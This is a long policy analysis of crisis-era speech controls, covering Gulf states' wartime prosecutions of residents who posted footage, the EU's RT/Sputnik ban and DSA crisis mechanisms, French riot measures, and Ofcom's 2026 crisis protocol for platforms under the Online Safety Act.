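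Kuwait's authorities took this argument very far. In Arab Times' *Kuwait sounds alarm on sharing crisis content* (2026), the cybercrime department's spokesman, Saud Al-Wazzan, described two offences. One was posting real images of an incident, which he said could help the enemy even if the person meant to raise awareness. The other was resharing a clip without verifying it, which counted as spreading rumours. Together, these covered almost any war video a resident might post. Al-Wazzan told people to send footage to the ministry and follow official sources.

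The military argument is strongest while an attack is under way. A delay of a few hours, as in Ukraine, removes much of the danger and still lets people publish. Some information stays sensitive for longer, such as the position of a battery that has not moved, but a narrower ban could cover that. In April Qatar's state-funded broadcaster, Al Jazeera, aired a documentary showing extensive damage to an airbase, a month after the authorities announced the arrests of 313 people accused of filming, sharing videos or spreading rumours. If the delay made the documentary safe to air, a similar delay would have made many residents' videos safe too.

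### Which arrests it could justify

Of the 25 people in the second Emirati case, the argument applies best to those who posted footage of interceptions or impacts as they happened. It could justify ordering them to stop, and perhaps penalizing those who knowingly ignored a clear rule. It is a poor reason to prosecute people for filming crowds, unless the background revealed something sensitive.

The argument does not apply to the seven accused of posting fakes or misplaced clips, since a fabricated explosion would give the attacker the wrong information. Prosecutors need a different justification for these cases, such as the risk of panic, and would have to show that a particular clip was likely to cause it. The argument also gives no reason to arrest the six accused of praising the enemy, or Al-Hussainan for his comedy sketch. Shihab-Eldin's video could have revealed little to Iran beyond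 what CNN's verification had already made public.

Two Bahraini cases are harder to judge. In one, the photojournalist Sayed Baqer Al-Kamel filmed a residential area after an apparent strike and shared the footage, which might have helped the attacker if he posted it quickly. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison, though local press groups said the rules on filming had not been clear when he was arrested. The sentence is hard to defend as proportionate, because nothing in the published case suggests he meant to help Iran.

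The other case involves a man whom Amnesty International calls Ali. On 28 February he reposted a video of an Iranian attack on an American base in Bahrain, the kind of footage an attacker could use. He deleted it about three hours later and shared an official warning against such videos. Police questioned him on 18 March, told him there had been a misunderstanding and had him sign a loyalty pledge. On 27 April the authorities revoked his nationality and that of a relative, without charging him with a crime. They removed both from the country on 9 May. A rule against live footage could have justified making Ali delete the video, which he had already done.

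Governments also had a commercial reason to suppress pictures of the war. Dubai and Doha depend on their reputation for safety to attract investors and tourists. After Emirati authorities arrested a photojournalist in March, some international news agencies stopped publishing original pictures of damage. Semafor found that even photographs of unusually empty malls and beaches disappeared. An Emirati foreign ministry official said that journalists could work freely within the law and that limits on filming were standard practice during heightened security. That may explain the permits for restricted areas, but it does not explain the missing photographs of malls and beaches, which could not have helped anyone aim a missile.

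### Older laws and new powers

Most of the early arrests were possible under existing law. By 6 March, Kuwaiti prosecutors were investigating 13 people over online rumours and malicious news, according to Arab Times' *13 Held in Custody in Kuwait for Inciting Panic and Spreading Rumors* (2026). The wartime bans set out what officials would now treat as dangerous, but many of the penalties came from older laws.

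| | Older laws | New measures in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None | Iranian attacks from 28 February |
| Who decided | Police, prosecutors and criminal courts | Security officials for the filming bans; the rulers of Kuwait and Bahrain for the decrees |
| Main examples | The UAE's 2021 cybercrime law, Qatar's 2014 cybercrime law and 2020 penal code amendment, Kuwait's State Security Law | Filming bans, Kuwait's Decree-Laws No. 13 and 47, and wider nationality powers |
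| Content covered | Rumours, false news and threats to public order, among other things | Strike footage, military information and, in Kuwait, harm to military reputation |
| Route of appeal | The courts | One final appeal in Kuwait's security courts; no court challenge to loss of nationality in Bahrain |
| End date | None | None for the decree-laws; the reported filming bans give no date |

Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in 2024, so no elected legislature voted on the new decree-laws. Bahrain still has a parliament, but on 28 April it approved a royal decree ending judicial review of nationality decisions. The day before, the government had announced that it was stripping 69 people and their families of citizenship.

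The prosecutions continued after the April ceasefire. On 15 June a Bahraini court sentenced 12 people to ten years each in cases involving support for Iranian attacks, sensitive data and images of restricted sites (Arab News, *Bahrain sentences 12 people to 10 years’ imprisonment for supporting Iranian attacks*, 2026). On 21 July Kuwait arrested the lawyer and journalist Mohammed Saleh Al-Sabti after he called for de-escalation in a television interview. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights found in *Exploiting the Wartime Context* (2026) that governments often cited security or disinformation without publishing enough to show what a person had done or how they could seek a review.

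The UAE was also using its false-news offence outside the war. In September the federal appeals court in Abu Dhabi fined seven people 500,000 dirhams each for spreading false information that contradicted official statements, according to عابد (2026), *«الاتحادية الاستئنافية» تدين 7 متهمين.. وتُغرّمهم 3.5 ملايين درهم*. They had also been convicted of conspiring to restrict competition, according to Al Bayan's *إدانة وتغريم 7 متهمين بنشر وتداول أخبار وبيانات زائفة* (2026), so this was apparently a business case. The case shows that the end of the fighting would not end prosecutions for contradicting the government, though it does not show that a wartime power had outlived the war, because the offence dates from 2021.

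Emirati officials are also expanding their ability to find such posts. At a police conference in November, the head of the National Media Authority, Mohammed Saeed Al Shehhi, said the UAE had used AI to identify misleading posts that targeted the country's reputation before, during and after the attacks. Ali reports in *How AI helped the UAE fight fake news during recent attacks* that the authority has created a National Narrative Department and is developing a single platform to monitor online information. Al Shehhi said that people, not AI, must make the final decisions, but the law already lets those people treat disagreement with an official statement as a crime.

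## The European Union's crisis powers over platforms

The Gulf states mostly punished individuals for what they posted, whereas the European Union has aimed its crisis measures at broadcasters and platforms. In March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. Later that year it adopted a law that lets its executive, the European Commission, require the largest platforms to respond to a crisis. The Commission has apparently never used that power. It has relied on public letters, requests for information and everyday supervision, none of which has an end date.

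| | RT and Sputnik ban | Article 36 | Article 48 protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | A serious threat to public security or health | Extraordinary circumstances affecting public security or health |
| Who decides | The Council, where all 27 governments must agree | The Commission, if national regulators recommend it | The Commission and the companies that take part |
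| Content covered | Everything from the listed outlets | Not specified; each company chooses its measures | Set in each protocol |
| Route of appeal | The EU's General Court | The EU's General Court | A company can decline to join |
| End | Six-month terms, with no limit on renewals | Three months, plus an extension of up to three | Set in each protocol |
| What remains | A longer list of outlets | The power itself, which has no end date | A first protocol, still in preparation |

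### The ban on RT and Sputnik

National authorities normally license broadcasters in Europe, and in February 2022 German regulators ordered RT's German channel off the air because it had no licence. On 1 March the Council, in which the member states' governments meet, instead used economic sanctions, adding RT and Sputnik to those it had first imposed on Russia in 2014. The amended regulation forbids companies to broadcast the listed outlets or help distribute their content, whether by cable, satellite, internet provider or video platform. The Commission told Google that search engines had to drop the outlets from their results and that social media companies had to delete ordinary users' posts that reproduced the outlets' material.

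RT's French subsidiary sued within days. In *RT France v Council*, the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, dismissed the case on 27 July 2022. RT France argued that only a national regulator could take it off the air. The court held that the Council could treat a coordinated propaganda campaign as a threat to the Union's public order and security, and could therefore use its foreign policy powers. It also held that the Council did not have to give RT France a hearing first, because the war had just begun and a delay would have defeated the ban's purpose.

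The court assessed free expression in much the same steps as the three-part test. It found enough evidence that the Russian state controlled the channel and that the channel's programmes had defended the invasion. It thought milder measures, such as warnings or bans on particular items, would not have worked as well. It also noted that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit propaganda for war. The Council did not have to prove that any single report was false.

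The court gave weight to the ban being temporary and reversible, since it was then due to expire on 31 July 2022. That argument has weakened as the Council has repeatedly extended the sanctions by six months, including an extension in December 2025 to 31 July 2026. Each extension requires all the governments to agree. The Council has also added outlets to the ban, including Voice of Europe, a website based in Prague, in May 2024 and eight more in February 2025. According to the preamble of the 2022 regulation, the ban should last until the aggression ends and Russia and its outlets stop conducting propaganda against the EU. The governments that impose the ban also judge whether the propaganda has stopped.

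Renewing the media ban requires unanimity, so any one government can end it. In January 2025 Hungary threatened to block renewal to get assurances about energy supplies, and gave way once it had them. The governments renew the ban together with restrictions on trade and finance, so they have little occasion to ask whether the ban itself is still necessary.

No court automatically reviews the EU's ban, whereas an Israeli court must review the closure of a foreign channel. RT France closed in early 2023 after the French authorities froze its accounts, and the EU's highest court never ruled on its appeal. In March 2025 the General Court dismissed another challenge, from Dutch internet providers. Internet providers also enforce the ban poorly. When ISD tested providers in six member states in 2025, they blocked fewer than a quarter of its attempts to reach sanctioned outlets.

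### How Article 36 works

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on the duties of online platforms. Negotiators had nearly finished it in March 2022 when the Commission proposed adding a crisis mechanism, prompted by the invasion, as DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s crisis approach* recounts. The final version, Article 36, applies only to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It works as follows:

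1. A crisis exists when extraordinary events seriously threaten public security or health, either across the EU or in a significant part of it.
2. The European Board for Digital Services, where each member state's regulator has one vote, recommends action by simple majority. The Commission cannot act without this recommendation.
3. The Commission adopts a decision addressed to one or more companies. It can require them to assess whether their services contribute significantly to the threat, take measures against that contribution, and report back. These demands must be strictly necessary and proportionate.
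4. Each company chooses its own measures. It might change its moderation, algorithms or advertising, promote trusted information, or work more closely with trusted flaggers, which are organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle first.
5. The Commission publishes the decision without undue delay. It monitors the measures and reports to the Board at least once a month.
6. The required actions end after three months at most. If the Board recommends it, the Commission can end them earlier or extend them by up to three months.
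7. The Commission reports to the European Parliament and the Council every year after such a decision, and in any event three months after the crisis ends.

Because companies choose their own measures, the Commission cannot use Article 36 to order the removal of a particular post, but it is less certain how free that choice would be. If the Commission considers the measures ineffective, it can consult the Board and then require the company to review them. DSA Observatory notes that the law does not specify what happens if the company reviews its measures and keeps them. Breaking the DSA can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, so a company told to review its measures would probably change them.

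The Commission is also closely involved in the Board's work, although it has no vote. One of its senior officials chairs the meetings and its staff chair all eight working groups, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Annual Work Plan*. Even so, the Commission would have to persuade a majority of national regulators, which is a stronger check than officials in India or Kuwait face.

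Labels applied by platforms would probably be the most useful measure against AI fakes, because propagandists can ignore the AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes. The DSA's list of possible measures includes prominent markings on realistic fake images, audio and video, and a company could choose this measure in response to a crisis decision. It could then leave a video of a bombing that never happened online with a label, though it would first have to detect that the video was fake.

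### Voluntary protocols under Article 48

Article 48 allows the Commission to agree on crisis protocols with platforms in advance. A protocol can commit them to display information from public authorities prominently, appoint a contact for crises, and move resources to handling complaints and reports of illegal content. Companies can refuse to join, but if a very large platform joins, independent auditors check whether it keeps its commitments, and a failure can eventually count against it in a case that leads to a fine.

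The DSA Observatory regards the trigger in Article 48 as narrower because it requires circumstances that actually affect public security or health, whereas Article 36 requires only a threat. But that threat must be serious, so either trigger could be considered narrower. The time limits differ more clearly, since Article 48 lacks Article 36's three-month maximum. The Commission only has to "aim to ensure" that an Article 48 protocol sets out when it starts, how long it lasts and how it protects fundamental rights.

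The rule on displaying official information covers information from member states' authorities or "other relevant reliable bodies" but doesn't specify who chooses those bodies. During a flood or an epidemic, displaying this information could help people find the right evacuation route or clinic. But if people are disputing how well the government handled the flood, the same rule could put the government's version at the top of users' screens.

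### What the 2022 objections changed

Civil society groups published a joint statement against the draft on 12 April 2022, with 38 signatories by DSA Observatory's count. The groups accepted the aim of getting platforms to act responsibly in a crisis. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, issued their objections in *Public statement on new crisis response mechanism and other last minute additions* (2022).

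| Objection | Final text |
|---|---|
| The Commission could declare an EU-wide emergency alone | It needs the Board's recommendation, but Parliament has no vote |
| "Crisis" was too vague | The definition is still broad, and the preamble's examples include "emerging conflicts" |
| Measures had no time limit | Three months, plus up to three more |
| No court would regularly review whether measures were necessary | The Commission judges this, and a court does so only if someone sues |
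| Talks with platforms could stay secret | The decision is public, but the talks need not be |

The groups got a time limit, although they had asked for a short sunset clause that Parliament could review. Article 36 does not expressly stop the Commission from adopting a new decision about the same war when the first one expires. The Commission would need another recommendation from the Board, so an endless series of decisions is unlikely but possible.

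The final text did not adopt their definition, which would have limited crises to threats that could seriously destabilise the basic constitutional, political, economic or social structures of the EU or a large part of it. A war outside Europe would seldom meet that standard, but it could well count as a serious threat to public security under the final text.

The most important remaining objection is secrecy. A published decision might only tell a company to reduce its contribution to a threat, while officials and the company work out in private which posts fewer people will see. The DSA's ordinary rules still apply during a crisis, which helps somewhat. A platform must give reasons when it removes or demotes a user's post for breaking the law or its own rules, and the user can complain to the platform and then to an outside dispute body. An Indian user whose post disappears without notice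 is in a far worse position. But if a platform changes its ranking for everybody, no user receives a notice to challenge.

### Breton's letters and the case against X

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, six weeks after the DSA began to apply to the first very large platforms. Old war footage and scenes from video games spread as if they showed the fighting. The Commission could not have used Article 36, because the Board did not exist until February 2024.

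Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, instead wrote public letters to the heads of X, Meta, TikTok and Google. He gave Elon Musk 24 hours to explain what X was doing about illegal content and disinformation. On 12 October the Commission formally requested information from X, with answers about its crisis protocol due within six days. It sent requests to Meta and TikTok a week later. It also urged member states to appoint their regulators early and coordinate through an informal network until the Board could meet. In December the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, partly over illegal content related to the attacks.

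Digital rights groups correctly complained that Breton had blurred the difference between illegal content and disinformation, and that the DSA contained no 24-hour deadline. EU law does not generally make false statements illegal. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, but leaves them considerable choice in how to do so. A company that received one of these letters could not easily tell which demands were legal duties and which were a commissioner's wishes. Americans call this kind of informal government pressure jawboning.

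The formal case moved much more slowly than the letters. The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. Eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* describes this as the first non-compliance decision under the DSA. The fine concerned X's blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not the posts about the war that had started the dispute two years earlier.

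The Commission also used its ordinary powers in December 2024, when Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The Commission ordered TikTok to preserve evidence and opened proceedings on how the company had managed the risks to the election.

This record partly supports the rights groups' claim in 2022 that existing powers would be enough, but it also shows a drawback they did not stress. Breton could write to Musk without a recommendation from the Board, a finding that X's response was inadequate, or a duty to withdraw his demands after three months. The safeguards in Article 36 do not protect anyone as long as the Commission can get similar results by other means.

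### The French riots of October 2026

Demonstrations over living costs and fuel prices in France on 17 October 2026 led to looting, arson and damage to public buildings. The Commission urged platforms to address the amplification of calls for violence and said that peaceful protest must be protected. It cited platforms' ordinary duty to reduce systemic risks and announced no formal proceedings, according to EconoTimes' *EU Defends Peaceful Protest in France, Urges Platforms to Curb Incitement* (2026).

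Some French politicians wanted much stronger measures. Former prime minister Gabriel Attal called for "targeted temporary blocking" of social networks, which RTL's *Couper les réseaux sociaux pour empêcher les violences* (2026) described as technically possible but tightly limited by French and European law. On 24 October, the prime minister's office considered cutting off TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. Two days later, the government proposed an amendment in the Senate giving platforms one hour to remove calls to insurrection or risk being blocked (Lausson, 2026, *Un amendement au Sénat obligerait TikTok, Instagram et X à retirer en…*).

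One hour is even less time than India allows. "Insurrection" is hard to apply that quickly, since protesters routinely call for governments to fall. Foreign influence is a poor justification for the measure, because European authorities concluded that foreign actors exploited the riots but did not incite them, according to Euronews' *Atores estrangeiros exploram motins na Europa mas não os incitaram* (2026).

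France blocked TikTok in its Pacific territory of New Caledonia for two weeks during deadly riots in May 2024. In April 2025, almost a year after the block ended, the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ruled it unlawful. The judges accepted that a government could interrupt a service in exceptional circumstances, but only for as long as it needed to find a less drastic measure. The government had imposed a total block with no fixed end, regardless of whether milder measures were available.

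### The protocol promised in the Democracy Shield

The Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief presented the European Democracy Shield on 12 November 2025, a programme of roughly fifty actions, most of them guidance, funding or voluntary cooperation. One of the more concrete actions is a "DSA incidents and crisis protocol" based on Article 48. According to the European Commission's *European Democracy Shield* (2025), the protocol will help authorities coordinate and react swiftly to "large-scale and potentially transnational information operations".

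A year later, there was still no protocol. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) discussed developing one at a meeting on 19 November 2026. The Commission's timetable allows until 2027 for the Shield's actions. The European Centre for Democratic Resilience, which is meant to support information sharing in such incidents, has progressed faster and began operating in February 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes aim at disinformation as new network bridges research and policy* (2026).

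Article 48 is for extraordinary circumstances that affect public security or public health, but the Shield refers to major incidents and interference in the "information environment". *EU's Democracy Shield Prioritizes Coordination with Tech Firms Over Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025) gives election interference as an example. In most months, at least one of the EU's 27 member states holds an important election. If suspected interference is enough to activate the protocol, crisis measures could become a normal part of European campaigns. The Commission already has election guidelines under the DSA, and in November 2026 it consulted on a revision that deals with generative AI. It could leave elections to those guidelines and reserve the protocol for dangers such as false evacuation orders.

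Parliament wants to go further than the Commission. On 15 September 2026 it adopted non-binding recommendations on the Shield by 420 votes to 220, with 26 abstentions, according to Mediafax's *Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania”* (2026). Alexandersson (2026), in *EU:s demokratisköld*, objected that they would extend a defence against covert foreign operations to domestic "disinformation", give "verified sources" more visibility and cut off advertising income from content classified as disinformation. Austria's far-right Freedom Party called the project a "censorship shield" in *Democracy Shield wird zum Zensurschild* (FPÖ, 2026). That label doesn't fit the Commission's version, which mostly creates networks and guidance. Alexandersson's objection is more specific and harder to dismiss, because an official who classifies a citizen's opinion as disinformation has to judge what it says,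 whereas a foreign state's bot network can be identified by its behaviour.

Trusted flaggers raise a similar concern. In October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, monitor public social media posts for illegal content connected to people smuggling and apply for trusted flagger status. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*, reports that 28 rights organisations asked the Commission to withdraw the proposed powers. Most of the 90 existing flaggers are not public bodies. One of the measures suggested for a crisis is that platforms work more closely with flaggers, so each government agency that becomes a flagger would gain influence over what platforms examine first during an emergency.

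### Disagreement over the threat

The Commission argues that authoritarian states, above all Russia, use fake accounts, cloned news sites and AI-generated content to weaken trust in democratic institutions. These operations can span several platforms and countries at once, so a national regulator may see only a small part of one. This is a good reason to share information quickly, but it is weaker evidence of how much damage the operations do. The Commission cites a survey in which more than seven in ten Europeans worried that disinformation influences voters' decisions, but the survey did not measure that influence.

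Quaritsch (2025), in *The European Democracy Shield*, thinks the Commission gives too much weight to foreign disinformation. Her policy brief for the Jacques Delors Centre cites research showing that most sources of false information regularly reach only a small share of social media users, and that repeated warnings make people distrust reliable media too. She adds that foreign governments also use cyberattacks, bribery and covert party funding, which better moderation will not stop. Her claim that fact-checking has proved largely ineffective is probably too strong, since experiments often find that a fact-check corrects the specific false belief, even if it rarely changes how people vote. She recommends enforcing the EU's existing digital laws before adding new strategies.

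American critics want less enforcement. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance accused EU "commissars" of planning to shut down social media during civil unrest. He was apparently referring to Breton, who had said after the French riots of 2023 that platforms could be banned if they failed to delete calls to revolt. In July 2025 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee argued that the DSA censors Americans, because companies tend to apply one set of moderation rules worldwide. In December the State Department barred Breton and four European campaigners from entering the United States.

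These critics are right to complain about Breton's letters and threats, but they describe the law less accurately. The DSA does not let the Commission shut down social media on its own authority when riots break out, and Article 36 lets the companies choose which measures to take. The fine on X, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio called an attack on the American people, did not require the company to delete any opinion.

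Washington's pressure may also have slowed enforcement. In November 2025, three weeks before the fine, Euronews (2025) linked the absence of sanctions to pressure from American technology companies backed by the Trump administration. If the Commission avoids formal decisions for fear of retaliation, it could have more reason to settle matters in private talks with platforms, an outcome the critics do not want and one that leaves users unable to challenge requests they never hear about.

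## Britain's 2026 crisis protocol for platforms

The European Commission needs the support of a majority of national regulators before it can use its crisis power under Article 36. Britain instead lets each platform decide whether a crisis has begun on its own service. Ofcom, the communications regulator, announced this system on 9 June 2026 in response to the riots that followed the 2024 murders in Southport. Section 175 of the Online Safety Act 2023 separately lets a minister make platforms publicly explain how they are responding to a threat.

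| | Crisis protocol | Section 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious threat to public safety, linked to a surge of certain illegal or harmful content | A threat to public health, public safety or national security |
| Who decides | Each company, for its own service | The Secretary of State, who directs Ofcom |
| Content covered | Terrorism, hate, threats and harassment, foreign interference; for children, also abusive and violent content | Not specified; the company describes its own response |
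| Route of appeal | The platform's ordinary complaints process | Judicial review |
| End | When the company decides, or after 90 days | The notice sets a date for the statement; the power has no end date |
| What remains | The protocol, an internal review and any lasting changes to moderation | The power |

### The Southport riots

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, a seaside town in north-west England. Police did not name him because of his age. Within hours, accounts on X gave him an invented name, Ali Al-Shakati, and claimed that he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat the year before. The attacker was born in Cardiff. A website that presented itself as a news channel repeated the story. By the next afternoon the Institute for Strategic Dialogue had counted more than 30,000 mentions of the false name on X, from over 18,000 accounts.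 X listed the name as a trending topic, and TikTok suggested it as a search.

Police said on 30 July that the name was wrong, but a crowd attacked Southport's mosque that evening. On 1 August a judge let the media identify the suspect. Three days later, rioters tried to set fire to hotels housing asylum seekers near Rotherham and in Tamworth. AI played a small part. The most damaging falsehood was a typed name, though one X account also posted an AI-generated picture of men in Muslim dress outside Parliament, one of them waving a knife.

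Official inquiries agreed that online content had made the disorder worse, but they differed on what else was to blame. The House of Commons science and technology committee concluded that platforms' recommendation algorithms had amplified misleading and hateful posts, and suggested that platforms should have emergency measures ready. The Home Affairs Committee said the lack of official information had left room for rumours, but it could not tell whether publishing more would have prevented the riots. The police inspectorate found no compelling evidence that any one group had planned them. Most offenders lived locally, and the inspectorate also cited deprivation and falling trust in the police as factors. None of these inquiries could establish how many rioters acted because of the false claims.

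### Who decides that a crisis has begun

Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) explains that the new measures cover platforms where users can see what other users post. A platform of any size is covered if it is at high risk of carrying terrorist content, hate, threats and harassment, or foreign interference. Large platforms, those with more than seven million monthly users in Britain, are covered even at medium risk. Search engines are exempt, and an AI chatbot is covered only if it also lets users see what other users post. Several respondents to Ofcom's consultation warned that the costs would be too high for small platforms, but Ofcom kept the high-risk ones in because harmful content often starts there before spreading to larger sites. It estimated that a small platform would spend between £700 and £4,800 preparing its protocol.

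A crisis is an "extraordinary situation" that seriously threatens public safety in the United Kingdom. It must also be highly likely that a significant increase in the listed content on the platform helped cause the threat, or that the threat has caused or will cause such an increase. A riot in one city can qualify, and so can an event abroad that endangers people in Britain. Ofcom set no figure for a "significant increase", so each company has to judge the change against what is normal on its own service.

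Several respondents to the consultation thought the measures would give the government emergency powers. Ofcom replied that neither it nor ministers can declare a crisis under them. It also rejected the idea of a democratically accountable body to make the decision, because no such body can see platforms' internal data at all hours, and because a surge on one platform may hardly affect another. Leaving the decision to platforms keeps it away from politicians, who might want to call a protest a crisis. But a company can ignore a real crisis because responding would be expensive, and users may never learn what it decided.

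### What the protocol contains

The written protocol must list the warning signs the company will watch for, such as a jump in complaints, news reports or information from the police, and explain how staff will monitor them. It must name a response team that includes people senior enough to make decisions quickly. It must set out what the company will do about the surge. Ofcom suggests moving moderators onto the problem, updating their instructions, searching for keywords and having staff review posts that are going viral.

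The protocol sets no deadline for removing posts. The think tank Demos wanted platforms to respond within eight hours, since harmful content tends to peak early. Ofcom asked them only to activate their plans "as soon as reasonably practicable", because it saw too little evidence for a single standard. In India, by contrast, platforms have three hours to take content down after receiving a government notice.

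Once a large platform decides that a crisis is happening or likely, it should open a dedicated channel for the police to contact it. Officers can use the channel to warn about a planned attack or a new code word. They cannot use it to get around the legal process for obtaining users' data, and the company does not have to remove a post because an officer mentions it.

The measures are recommendations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that a company that follows all the relevant measures in a code is treated as meeting the corresponding duties in the Act. A company may use other methods if it can show they work as well. Ignoring the code is not itself an offence, but courts and Ofcom must consider it where relevant. Breaking the underlying duties can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Most large companies will therefore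 probably treat the code as binding.

The government laid the measures before Parliament on 18 June, and either House then had 40 days to reject them. Ofcom issued them on 12 October, and they came into force on 2 November 2026, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's record of the Act's implementation. They have no expiry date, but Ofcom must keep its codes under review.

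### The review after 90 days

The company should record its key decisions and assess whether the protocol worked when the crisis ends or after 90 days, whichever comes first. Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* (2026), the company does not have to publish the protocol or this review. Ofcom can ask to see the review but will not collect reviews routinely.

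Ofcom's June statement advises companies not to keep a protocol active for more than 90 days, but the code requires only the review. If the threat continues, Ofcom expects companies to move from crisis response to "business as usual" adjustments suited to a "new normal". A company could therefore entrench its stricter keyword filters by no longer calling them temporary, and outsiders would struggle to detect this without access to the reviews.

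### Three posts in a riot

The protocol's most important feature is that it covers content that is already illegal or that the Act already treats as harmful to children.

Suppose someone uses AI to make a video in which a local councillor appears to tell people to burn down a hotel housing asylum seekers. The call is illegal however the video was made. In August 2024 a court jailed a man for 20 months over Facebook posts that urged people to attack such a hotel in Leeds. If similar posts multiply, the platform can activate its protocol and search for copies without a legal definition of synthetic content or proof that the video is fake. A call to wreck an empty office, with no racial or religious motive, might be harder to fit under the listed harms, although it would still encourage a crime.

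Suppose someone sincerely repeats the rumour that a murder suspect is an asylum seeker. The Act's false communications offence covers messages that the sender knows to be false and sends with intent to cause non-trivial harm. This person believes the rumour, so repeating it is lawful unless it breaks some other law, for example by stirring up racial hatred. Ofcom's 2025 consultation wrongly cited a woman's conviction for false communications as evidence for the new measures. Police had arrested her but released her without charge. Ofcom apologised after the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, pointed out the error.

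The platform may still label, demote or remove the rumour under its own rules, and may treat it as a sign that a crisis is likely, but the protocol does not call for suppressing it. If Southport happened again, the false name could spread all afternoon before the threats and incitement that the protocol covers appeared. That is a real drawback, but the alternative is to let somebody decide which lawful claims are too dangerous to repeat while the facts are still unclear, and Britain's wartime rumour prosecutions are a poor precedent for that.

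Finally, suppose a bystander posts an authentic video of police officers hitting a protester. Such a video can matter a great deal in a crisis like the 2026 Southampton riots, which were over how the police had responded to a fatal stabbing. The video is legal even though it might anger viewers, so the code for adults gives a platform no reason to remove it.

The measures in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children Code of Practice* (2026) cover violent content, including footage of real and serious violence against a person. If the beating is severe enough, the platform may have to keep the video from children even though it is true and important. Adults should still be able to see it, but a platform that does not know its users' ages may hide it from many adults too.

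The police channel also creates a risk that a nervous company might demote the video because an officer called it inflammatory, even if the officer never asked for its removal. British officials have raised lawful criticism of the police with platforms before. During the 2024 riots, a government team wrote to TikTok about, among other things, claims of "two-tier" policing, according to emails that a US congressional committee later published. The code should require companies to record every such contact, but Ofcom only suggests that the review might include details of dealings with outside bodies.

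### Ofcom's free speech assessment

Ofcom concluded that the measures do not directly harm free expression, because they do not tell companies how to moderate during a crisis. It accepted that some companies might put speed before accuracy and remove lawful posts, including journalism and political or religious speech. It considered a higher risk of such mistakes "likely to be proportionate", since crises are rare and illegal content can do great damage during them.

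The argument from rarity is weaker because each platform decides for itself whether an event meets the definition of a crisis, and a local disturbance can be enough. Mistaken removals also do more harm in a crisis, when a deleted video may be the only evidence of what happened. One respondent proposed a fast process for reviewing and restoring lawful posts. Ofcom declined to add one and relied on the existing appeals procedures, which it did not design for a riot that may be over in two days.

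Some planned protections are also not ready. The Act gives the largest platforms special duties to protect journalism and content of democratic importance. Ofcom (2023) expects to finish its policy on those duties by mid-2027 at the latest, according to its implementation timetable, last updated in July 2026. For now, platforms must at least have regard to free expression when they design their safety measures.

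### Objections from both sides

About 50 organisations and individuals commented on the proposal, and many wanted opposite changes. The fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the proposal was too narrow. It wanted the definition of a crisis to include events such as pandemics and natural disasters, and clear rules for misinformation connected with serious incidents. Full Fact also argued that fact-checkers needed live data from platforms, and that Community Notes could not replace fact-checkers because the notes had been too slow and too hard to see in 2024.

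Ofcom answered that it could not include lawful misinformation, because its codes can only recommend ways to meet duties that Parliament has put in the Act. The protection for lawful falsehood therefore comes mostly from the Act rather than from Ofcom's own choice. This makes it firmer, since a future head of Ofcom cannot drop it after the next riot.

The Free Speech Union argued that the proposal already went too far, because Ofcom's idea of a crisis exceeded what the Act allowed and words such as "harm" and "hate" were subjective. Ofcom replied that the Act and the codes define both terms. That answers the complaint about wording, but moderators still have to apply the definitions to thousands of angry posts in a night. In October 2026 the Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which Ofcom set up under the Act to advise on disinformation, wrote that overreacting to false information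 may be a greater threat than the false information itself.

Full Fact and other groups also asked for more transparency, including detailed logs of what companies decide in a crisis. Such logs could show that a platform ignored incitement or that it deleted lawful criticism, so the request deserved a better answer than it got. Ofcom now requires companies to record key decisions, but a full log with reasons, times and the teams responsible is optional. It refused to require companies to publish their reviews because these may contain confidential business information. Companies could publish a version without those details.

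### The minister's power under section 175

The Secretary of State can use section 175 when there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances threaten public health, public safety or national security. The minister can direct Ofcom to send a "public statement notice" to one company or to all regulated services. Each recipient must publish a statement, by a set date, about the steps it is taking in response to the threat. The minister can also direct Ofcom to prioritise particular aims in its media literacy work for a specified period.

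The power has clear limits. A notice cannot order a company to remove a post or block a user. It also does not trigger the crisis protocol, though Ofcom says a company that receives one should consider it alongside its own warning signs. The minister must publish the reasons for any direction made on public health or safety grounds. The company's reply is also public, which is an improvement on private letters from officials.

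But section 175 is broader than the protocol because it covers health emergencies and does not require any increase in illegal content. During an epidemic, a minister could make a platform publicly explain what it was doing while lawful but false claims about a vaccine circulated. The company could truthfully say it was doing nothing, but few would want to publish that. The minister does not need prior approval from Parliament or a judge, and does not have to publish reasons when acting on national security grounds.

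Under section 44, the Secretary of State may direct Ofcom to change a draft code for certain public policy reasons, but according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology the minister chose not to do so here. This power could not extend the protocol to lawful falsehoods among adults, because the Act contains no duty covering such content for the code to implement. An earlier version of the bill would have required large platforms to address some legal content harmful to adults. The government dropped that requirement in 2022 after free speech objections, so restoring it would take a new vote in Parliament.

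## Meta's crisis protocol and its Oversight Board

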